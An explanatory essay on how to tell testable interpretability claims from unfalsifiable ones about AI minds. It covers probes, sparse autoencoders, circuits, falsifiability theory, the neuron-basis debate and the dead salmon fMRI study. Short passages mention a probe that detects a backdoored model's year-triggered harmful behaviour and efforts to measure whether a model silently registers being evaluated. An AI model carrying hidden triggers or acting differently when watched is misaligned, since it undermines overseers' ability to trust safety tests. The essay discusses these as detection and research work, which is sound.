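# Telling testable interpretability research from unfalsifiable claims about AI minds

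## What interpretability research claims about a model

Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network turns an input into a prediction through many rounds of arithmetic, using a large collection of numbers called weights. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and inspecting them does not show why a network gave one answer and not another. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, tries to explain this by examining the network's internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the branch's roots to work in the 1980s on how networks spread a concept over many units. Researchers later studied image networks and then language models, and by mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of weights.

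Some interpretability researchers describe a pattern of numbers that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Others write that a model has something like emotions, or that it can introspect. These claims differ in strength and need different evidence.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT2-small, an early model that researchers still use for experiments, each vector has 768 numbers. The transformer then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

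Each layer has two parts. The attention module, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel, moves information from one token's position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ).

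This running sum is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to it.

A network's activations at a layer are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. They change with each text, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. A list of 768 activations is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers take certain vectors in that space, called directions, to stand for concepts. They use how far the activation vector extends along a direction as a measure of how strongly the concept is present.

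### What each method gives the researcher

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. They fit it to activations from labeled texts, then test it on new texts. A linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the activation and W and b are learned in training. Researchers get an accuracy figure and, if the probe is linear, the direction W.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It is a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, each scaled by its strength. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features, so most features stay at zero for any one input. Training does not name the features, so a person or another language model names them after looking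 at the texts on which each is most active.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. They draw it as a diagram in which the nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features and the edges show how information flows between them. They usually also propose a function for each node.

Interventions supply the causal evidence. The researcher changes a model's activations and measures how its output changes. Ablation removes part of the activations, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces an activation with the one from a different input, and steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. The researcher often measures the effect as the change in the gap between two logits, such as those for "great" and "terrible".

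### Five claims about one film review

Suppose a language model processes a short film review. Researchers might make any of the following claims about the model, each asserting more than the one before it.

| Claim level | The claim about the review | What the evidence has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A probe can read the review's sentiment from a layer | Accuracy on new texts, above what suitable controls reach |
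| Use | A change to the sentiment there changes the output | An intervention that shifts the answer, where random directions do not |
| Mechanism | A named circuit computes the sentiment | Tests that the named parts are needed, suffice, and do the jobs assigned to them |
| Mental function | The model judges the review to be sad | A definition of judging with consequences to check, and tests that simpler processes would fail |
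| Experience | The model feels sadness | A defended theory that ties feeling to something measurable |

A thorough case study supports the first three claims. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote template reviews whose adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative, and looked for a direction that separated the two groups. Five fitting methods gave similar directions in GPT2-small's first layer, with cosine similarities between 73% and 99% (100% means the same direction). A random direction had a similarity of at most 2.4% with any of them. The team then took tokens from ordinary web text that lay at the far ends of each direction and had GPT-4 label them as positive or negative. The labels matched the tokens' positions on the direction in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the fitting method. These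 results support a claim of presence.

In the philosophical account that *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies to probes, successful decoding bears on whether a state carries information and whether the network could use it. Whether the network does use it is a separate question. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can find information a network doesn't need for its task. They trained pre-transformer networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help. A probe on one of these networks still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. The first result alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network uses tense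 to do the task. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors used to start training. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy in that type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

To support the claim that a model uses its sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues took the activation along that direction from one text and patched it into the model's run on a text of opposite sentiment, changing nothing else. In pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion weights, patching along the best direction reversed the model's prediction in all of the template reviews and in 53.5% of pairs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film-review sentences. A random direction reversed 0.6% of the Treebank pairs. The direction from a logistic regression probe reversed 16.8%, although that method had given the most accurate labels in GPT2-small.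 The best direction was expected to do better because it had been tuned for its effect on the output, but the gap shows that a direction that labels sentiment accurately may not be effective for changing the model's output.

They also ablated the direction at every token and layer of a larger model, pythia-2.8b, and tested it on reviews it had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed the figures by less than 1%. If accuracy hadn't changed, the result would have been harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, a network may store the same information redundantly and keep working when one part is removed.

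A direction that the model uses may be only a small part of how it represents sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe 221 everyday events both positively and negatively, in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they found a shared sentiment direction that generalised well to new events. The average positive-negative difference aligned with it almost exactly (median cosine of 0.95 or higher), but for individual pairs, removing the direction left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference. What remained was partly organised by tone and audience, and adding some of it back to Llama changed the tone of its writing while the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of outputs. These results rule out the claim that this direction is the model's representation of sentiment,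 but not the weaker claim that it affects sentiment.

To claim a mechanism, researchers have to say which parts of the model do what. For the template reviews in GPT2-small, Tigges and colleagues proposed a circuit of nine attention heads. Some heads pick up sentiment from the adjective and the verb and add it to the vector at the word "movie" near the end of the prompt. Others collect it from all three places and carry it to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. It was unexpected that sentiment would be stored at a neutral word, and the team found something similar at commas in the larger model. Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb positions flipped 97% of predictions, while patching those positions only along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%. The team conceded that they had probably missed some of the circuitry.

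A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the network runs on activations from an altered input. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits rarely meet both conditions while staying small, and typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Evidence that a model uses a direction cannot establish which circuit produces a behaviour, because a direction can affect the output through many different arrangements of components. Peer review does not always settle the question either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two reviewed papers that gave contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour, until a third paper found each partly right.

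The name researchers give a component can claim more than their tests have shown, even when the component is well tested. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data includes no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words. Researchers can't tell from that data whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male", and whether the model is biased depends on which it is. To find out, they would need inputs where only one of the two applies, such as a man who is not a doctor.

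The same difficulty grows when the name is a word for a mental act. The claim that the model judges the review to be sad adds an act of judging and also replaces "negative" with "sad". A warm review of a tragedy is positive and sad, while an irritated review of a comedy is negative but not sad. A direction fitted to words like "incredible" and "horrible" therefore measures how positive or negative a review is, not how sad it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this error a mismatch between the claim and the estimand, which is the quantity a study estimates.

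The other change is the word "judges". A person who judges a review to be sad will say so if asked, will probably reply to its writer gently, and will reconsider if the last line turns out to be a joke. Researchers who say that a model judges need to specify which such consequences they mean, then run tests that a model merely tracking sad words would fail. A circuit diagram does not provide that definition. A claim about judging does not strictly need a complete circuit either, and behaviour across many tasks might support it better. The levels rank how much is being claimed, and researchers need not work through them in order.

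*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports a direction for "sad" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work. The paper's emotion directions are active for the emotions of the user, of fictional characters and of the model's own assistant persona. Strong activation of the "sad" direction on a film review could therefore mean that the film is sad, that the reviewer is sad, or that the model has reached a verdict.

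The claim that a model feels something goes further still, because it is about phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Every experiment so far measured what activations predict or what they cause. A model that felt sadness would produce the same probe accuracies and patching results as a model with identical activations that felt nothing. To infer feeling from function, a researcher needs an additional premise, a theory that anything with a certain property has experience, and that theory needs support from outside the network. Sofroniew and colleagues accordingly state that their results do not imply any subjective experience.

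### Why the level of a claim matters now

AI companies already use such measurements when they assess their models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, lists emotion probes among the methods of a "model welfare assessment", an inquiry into whether the model has well-being that deserves protection. The card also describes attempts to measure whether the model registers that it is being evaluated without saying so, which affects how far its behaviour in safety tests can be trusted.

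Some of these purposes require only a modest claim. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a model that researchers had given a hidden harmful behaviour, triggered by a particular year in the prompt. The probe identified almost perfectly which inputs triggered the behaviour, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Such a warning system needs the information to be present and reliably readable. It doesn't require that the model use the direction the probe reads, let alone that the model intend anything.

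Welfare decisions rely on the upper levels, where the evidence is weakest. The LessWrong post *fable and mythos model welfare* reports that when Anthropic assessed a later model, Mythos 5, the emotion probes showed more joy and less sadness if the interviewer first introduced the company's welfare team. This is unremarkable as a finding about which emotion concepts are active, but treating it as evidence of how the model is faring requires explaining whether the introduction changed the model's condition or only the part it was playing. Models' own testimony would be useful here if they could introspect, but reports that they can are mixed. Barez and colleagues conclude that models can have privileged access to their own internals on certain tasks, but not reliably.

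In October 2026 Anthropic nevertheless announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards Claude. The rule grew out of the company's welfare research, according to *Is AI conscious?* by the columnist Elgan (2026), who thinks Anthropic is irrational on the subject. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026), a co-founder of DeepMind, holds that AI systems feel nothing and that training them to believe they might be conscious could make them impossible to control. He quotes Anthropic's published position, which is that it does not know whether Claude's interests carry moral weight. No patching result from the sentiment study would count against either view. For each claim, from the probe reading to the feeling, the question is whether any test could show it to be wrong, and which one.

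## What makes a claim testable

Karl Popper gave the best-known account of testability in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would contradict it, though no number of white swans could prove it. Popper based his account on this asymmetry. A claim can be falsifiable even if it is true or nobody has tested it yet. Some claims are more falsifiable than others because they rule out more observations, and so carry more information.

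Plain existence claims are hard to falsify. No single observation can refute "There is a black swan somewhere", since the swan could be somewhere nobody has looked. Some interpretability claims have the same form. A failed search can't refute the claim that a model has a direction for deception, because the direction might lie in another layer or a better probe might find it. The claim becomes falsifiable when researchers specify the layer, the texts and the accuracy a probe has to reach.

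### Objections to Popper's criterion

A hypothesis rarely yields a prediction on its own. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument in 1951 to the whole of human knowledge, including logic. Suppose that a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O does not occur. Then

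(H and A) → O; not O; therefore not-H or not-A.

When a prediction fails, a researcher can't determine by logic alone whether to give up the theory or an assumption used to derive the prediction. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit they had calculated with Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the laws and dropped the assumption that there were no more planets, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet exists. Einstein showed in 1915 that Newton's theory of gravity was at fault.

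When ablating (removing) a neuron has little or no effect, the result refutes the claim that the network relies on that neuron only if no other neurons carry the same information. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues reported a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) recounts that other researchers later ablated this neuron and found that the network could label sentiment almost as well as before. The assumption that no other neurons carry the same information matters in practice. In image networks, removing single neurons suggested that those most selective for one class of image were no more important than the rest, while removing many together suggested that selectivity helped slightly.

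Researchers can, however, test an auxiliary assumption separately. Ablating a neuron shows only what happens to a network that was trained with that neuron in place. To test whether networks need selective neurons at all, Leavitt and Morcos trained some with a penalty on selectivity. These networks performed about as well without selectivity, and sometimes better. The problem Duhem described therefore makes refutation slower and more laborious, but not impossible.

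The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out in 1970 that scientists seldom abandon a theory over one failed prediction, and that they can adjust the assumptions around it indefinitely. He proposed judging the series of adjustments instead. A research programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate results that are already known. Someone who blames the sentiment neuron's failed ablation on backup neurons has made a progressive adjustment if they go on to find the backups and show that removing all of them together destroys the ability. But Lakatos's standard sets no deadline, so defenders of a stagnating programme can always say that the new predictions are still to come.

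In 1983, the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that no criterion separates all science from all non-science. Popper's criterion, falsifiability, would count belief in a flat Earth as scientific, because observations can contradict it and have done so. Laudan recommended giving up the word "pseudoscience" and asking which claims the evidence supports. His argument counts against using falsifiability to classify whole fields, but we can still ask whether a single claim is falsifiable.

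### The letter against integrated information theory

A dispute in consciousness research shows why the distinction matters. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with a quantity called integrated information, or Φ. Roughly, Φ measures how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts taken separately. In September 2023, 124 researchers, including the neuroscientists Joseph LeDoux and Hakwan Lau, signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience.

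A few months earlier, a consortium had presented the first results from an experiment that tested predictions from IIT against those of a rival theory, and press reports had described IIT as a leading theory of consciousness. The signatories objected that the predictions did not follow from the theory's core. The core implies, for example, that a suitably connected grid of logic gates could be conscious while doing nothing, and nobody knows how to check this. The philosopher David Chalmers compared the label to a nuclear bomb dropped on a regional dispute, though he agreed that IIT had many problems.

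Proponents of IIT had made a prediction that could fail. They expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as a person was looking at an image. The consortium tested 256 people and reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it had not found this sustained synchronisation. The rival theory's proponents had predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared, and that was mostly missing too.

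Calling the whole theory pseudoscience obscures the difference between these claims. The prediction about synchronisation was testable and did badly, while the claim that Φ is consciousness has no agreed test. The signatories had a serious point about how the two are connected, since a theorist could give up the prediction and keep the core, as Duhem described. But making that point requires examining the theory one claim at a time. Interpretability claims also need to be examined separately, because researchers may use one method to support both a claim about a sentiment direction and a claim about a model's feelings.

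### How severe a test is

Falsifiability alone is a weak requirement, because a claim can be falsifiable and still face only tests it would pass even if it were false. In books published in 1996 and 2018, the philosopher Deborah Mayo focused on the quality of the test. In her account, a claim has passed a severe test if the results agree with it and the test would very probably have produced results that agreed less well had the claim been false.

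Mayo does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, but doing so shows how much severity matters. Let p be the probability someone gives to a claim before the test, t the chance that the claim passes if it is true, and f the chance that it passes if it is false. By Bayes's theorem, the probability after a pass is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a claim has a 0.3 probability of being true and, if true, would pass a test 90% of the time. If the test is easy, and false claims pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 0.33. If the test is severe, and false claims pass it only 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 0.89. Failing the severe test also lowers the probability more, to about 0.04 rather than 0.18. Matching one pass on the severe test would take around 25 independent passes on easy tests.

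A researcher might read the twenty texts that most activate a feature and decide that the feature stands for legal disputes. People are good at finding themes, so they would probably find a plausible label even for a feature that mixes several things, and a false label therefore has a high chance of passing this test. That chance would be lower if the researcher had to predict, from the label alone, how the feature responds to new texts, including near misses such as a family quarrel or a law student's timetable. Published studies often report how well a method works when there is something to find. They less often report how likely a false claim is to pass, which researchers can estimate only by running the method where the claim is known to be false.

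### Stronger and weaker hypotheses about networks

Leavitt and Morcos applied Popper's standard of falsifiability to interpretability research and showed how to improve a hypothesis step by step. Their example is a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one feature of the input, such as curves, than to others.

| Grade | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
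| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how a network functions | Nobody has said what being a "foundation" involves, so no result counts against it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | It could fail, but some would exist by chance, and they could exist without mattering |
| Average | If the network needs selectivity for its best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | It names a causal role, an experiment and an outcome |
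| Strong | Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, ablating those should cost more | It predicts the size and place of the effect and sets a rival against it |

Mayo's criterion explains the ranking. Ablating almost any neuron might slightly reduce a network's accuracy, so the average hypothesis could pass even if selectivity played no role. A loss that is confined to round objects and grows with each neuron's selectivity is much less likely to occur by accident. Leavitt and Morcos also say the strong version separates what is necessary from what is sufficient. That seems too generous, because both of its experiments remove activity, and Leavitt and Morcos themselves note that ablating single neurons can't establish sufficiency.

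Leavitt and Morcos were reacting to a literature that relied heavily on pictures, such as saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image led a network to its answer. If the maps did explain the answers, people who saw them should be better at predicting the network's answers. Leavitt and Morcos cite one experiment in which the maps didn't improve people's predictions and another in which they helped only weakly.

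Six years later, Lee and colleagues went further, arguing that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them to evaluate a model. They call a claim reproducible if the method behind it finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and when the inputs change. A predictive claim would let researchers anticipate which inputs the model will fail on, for example by building a set of difficult cases before its release.

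In their assessment, research that uses interventions meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than research that relies on pictures, but its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. One success they mention is Sieve, a set of SAEs trained on computer code. Strengthening its features for regular expressions, a notation for search patterns, made a model better at problems that required them. They also find that steering a feature often changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. Sometimes several different features appear to control the same behaviour. In another example they cite, researchers identified a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

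Lee and colleagues call such claims unfalsifiable, but some may simply be false. If researchers said that the feature represents refusal in any kind of text, the web text proved them wrong, so their claim was falsifiable. If they never said where the claim was supposed to hold, they can respond to each failure by narrowing its scope, and then it can't be shown wrong. Stating the scope in advance prevents this.

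The three demands also differ in how much evidence a claim gains by meeting them. Reproducibility is necessary, but a flawed method can give the same wrong answer every time. A correct prediction about untested inputs is better evidence, because a false claim is unlikely to yield one.

### When researchers start without a hypothesis

Much interpretability research is exploratory. Researchers browse neurons or features without a hypothesis, notice a pattern and then decide what to claim. In confirmatory research, they first state the hypothesis and what would count as failure, then collect data that played no part in suggesting it. Exploratory results cannot severely test a hypothesis that researchers chose because it fitted those results. Exploratory work is still valuable, and Leavitt and Morcos defend intuition as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. The problem is presenting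 exploratory findings as confirmatory. Preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results, is meant to prevent this.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a widely read exploratory piece offering what he called a working hypothesis about individual neurons, the units inside a network's MLPs. Many researchers had given up on studying neurons directly because so many seemed polysemantic, or responsive to unrelated things. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If that is right, researchers have to untangle the network before they can study it, and SAEs are one way to do that.

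Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition but now thinks that he and others misread it. He argues that most apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and develops others from it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. He did not yet understand about 2% to 4%.

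The hypothesis leads to predictions that could turn out false. If superposition is what makes neurons look messy, neurons in a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. On Cammarata's account, they should instead become coarser, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network has a neuron for each. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports finding coarser neurons and no arbitrary mixtures. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) also relays the essay's claim that SAEs mostly found copies of neurons that were already there. Recursive generalization also implies that copies of a network saved during training should show the intermediate step, such as "diy", before the distant one. Cammarata says that this holds everywhere he has looked. He also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit like the one that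 first suggested superposition, so critics could look for one as a counterexample.

The 90% figure is harder to refute. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he would call related. If "related" is defined loosely enough, almost any two topics qualify, and no neuron could count against the hypothesis. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron have all changed since then, so it is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the networks.

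Other researchers disagreed about how much the essay had established. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

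Potts's description is close to Cammarata's own, and a hunch can still be useful if it leads to tests it might fail. Hilton's 0.01% would also need a definition of understanding before anyone could check it. That figure and the 90% could both be true, because researchers could have a short description of nearly every neuron in a model and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer.

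### What the follow-up measurements found

Part of the case for neurons predates the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers need no more neurons than SAE features to describe a given computation in a model. The essay prompted more direct tests.

In November a Goodfire team that included Cammarata published measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) begins by listing three ways the idea could have failed. Single neurons might have no identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when they are active. The team, whose first author also led the sentiment study, found that none of the three was the case. Setting the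 weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they examined to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, although some were truly polysemantic.

Some tests of the descriptions are harder to pass than others. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. A neuron for Colorado would pass it with the description "places in the American West", because random text seldom mentions either. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to simulate activations word by word, and the simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neurons. In another, new texts written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection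 of ten billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were vague or wrong.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons in open models add to the residual stream. It reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but it adds the token "John" in both cases.

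This supports Cammarata's general picture but doesn't confirm the 90%, because the count includes only neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at the same time. It would miss a neuron that contributed one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. Facts also remained spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, though the neurons involved generally stood for related concepts.

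*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks, which comes closer to Lee and colleagues' demand for prediction. It selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. If the neurons' apparent meanings were illusory, these neurons should have been poor detectors. The neurons generally beat keyword search, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

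The most critical of these measurements came from outside both companies, from a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, and repeats the measurement on 23 open ones. It reports how many neurons each model had to keep for each token when the loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The share fell and the number rose with model size in all four families of conventional models tested.

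Whether this counts against the essay depends on what "clean" means. Larger models are cleaner if it means that a model uses a small fraction of its neurons at a time, but less clean if it means that a person could follow what the model does on one token. Cammarata does not specify which he means in his working hypothesis, so both sides can cite the same measurement.

The group also found that Goodfire's choice of model and its counting rule affected its result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts, while one shared expert processes every token. Goodfire left the shared expert untouched and kept 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts. Counting the shared expert, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, while ranking all the active neurons together keeps 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts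 models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group has not run that check on Goodfire's model and says the result may not carry over.

None of this tests the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will. For the result to count for or against Cammarata, the group will need to define "one job" and decide how weak an activation to include before anyone labels a neuron. It will also need to put random mixtures of neurons through the same procedure to see how often the labellers find a single job where there is none.

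## The dead salmon study and false positives from many tests

Brain imaging researchers faced the problem of chance patterns long before interpretability researchers did. Their best-known demonstration of it is a scan of a dead salmon, which inspired the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

### What an fMRI scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds, which slightly alters the magnetic signal that the scanner picks up.

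The scanner takes readings from voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. A voxel is often a cube about 3 mm across. At that size, a whole-brain scan has roughly 50,000 voxels, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. To find where a task changes brain activity, researchers usually run a separate statistical test on every voxel, comparing its signal during the task with its signal at rest. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the task had no effect on the voxel. Researchers then colour in the voxels whose p-values fall below a chosen threshold.

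### Scanning the salmon

Craig Bennett and his colleagues first used the salmon as a test object for their scanner. Researchers normally use a balloon of mineral oil, but Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* recounts that the team wanted something with several types of tissue. They tried a pumpkin and a Cornish game hen, then bought a whole Atlantic salmon. They ran the full procedure for a planned study of people and set the data aside until one of them needed an example of improper analysis for a seminar. They presented the results at the Human Brain Mapping conference in June 2009, as Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* reported.

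*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), describes an 18-inch salmon that "was not alive at the time of scanning". The team showed it photographs of people in social situations, with 12 seconds of rest between presentations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They then searched 8,064 voxels for differences between the photograph and rest periods. A voxel passed if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three voxels.

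Sixteen voxels passed the significance threshold, in one cluster in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. When the team repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

Noise alone would give about 8 of 8,064 voxels a p-value below 0.001 on average. Finding 16 does not suggest anything beyond noise. The team had smoothed the images, as is usual, so neighbouring voxels tended to pass or fail the threshold together, and the total could vary widely from scan to scan. They also did not account for the similarity between successive readings, and this omission can make p-values too low.

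### The arithmetic of many tests

Suppose that a researcher runs 10,000 independent tests on pure noise and counts every p-value below 0.001 as a finding. The expected number of false findings is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10,

and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. The same arithmetic applies to language models. GPT2-small has 36,864 neurons in its MLPs. If a researcher sorted texts into two groups at random and tested every neuron for a difference between them, about 37 neurons would pass.

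The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% error rate over 10,000 tests, the threshold becomes

0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005.

The expected number of false findings drops from 10 to 0.05, so about 95 in 100 such searches would find nothing. The Bonferroni correction limits the familywise error rate, the probability of one or more false findings in the whole set of tests. It works whether or not the tests are independent. But neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so the correction is stricter than necessary for brain scans and misses many real effects. Bennett's team limited the familywise error rate with a method that accounts for the smoothness of the image.

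Their other correction controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all the findings. At a rate of 5%, a researcher who reports 100 voxels should expect no more than about five to be false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

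k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × 0.05.

The k tests with the smallest p-values then count as findings. A p-value on its own has to meet the Bonferroni threshold, but a hundred together only have to be below 100 times that threshold, so the procedure is more lenient when many voxels respond to the task. When no voxels respond, the share of false findings is 100% in any search that produces findings. The average share therefore stays at 5% only if 95% of searches produce none.

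The table below compares the three approaches over 10,000 independent tests. For the last two columns, 200 of the tests have a real effect that shifts the test statistic by four standard deviations.

| Approach | Threshold with 200 real effects | Chance of any finding in pure noise | Real effects found | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.001 | Over 99.99% | 164 | 10 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.000005 | 5% | 68 | 0.05 |
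| False discovery rate at 5% | About 0.00085 | 5% | 161 | 8 |

With this many real effects, the uncorrected threshold of 0.001 does almost as well as controlling the false discovery rate. But researchers don't know beforehand how many real effects there are. About 6% of the findings would be false in this example, while all of them would be false in the salmon.

### What the salmon showed

A dead fish can't think about photographs, so every voxel that passed the significance threshold was a false positive. The study showed that an uncorrected search can find activity where there can be none, but a single scan can't show how often this happens. The study also didn't show that fMRI findings in general are false, since the corrected analyses of the same data found no active voxels.

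Bennett, Baird and colleagues published a full paper under the same title in 2010. In it they discuss the common practice of using a threshold between 0.001 and 0.005 and ignoring clusters below a minimum size, typically 6 to 20 voxels, instead of applying a formal correction. Their own minimum was only three voxels because the salmon's brain was so small, but they cite simulations in which a larger minimum of ten voxels, with a threshold of 0.005, would almost always produce clusters from random noise.

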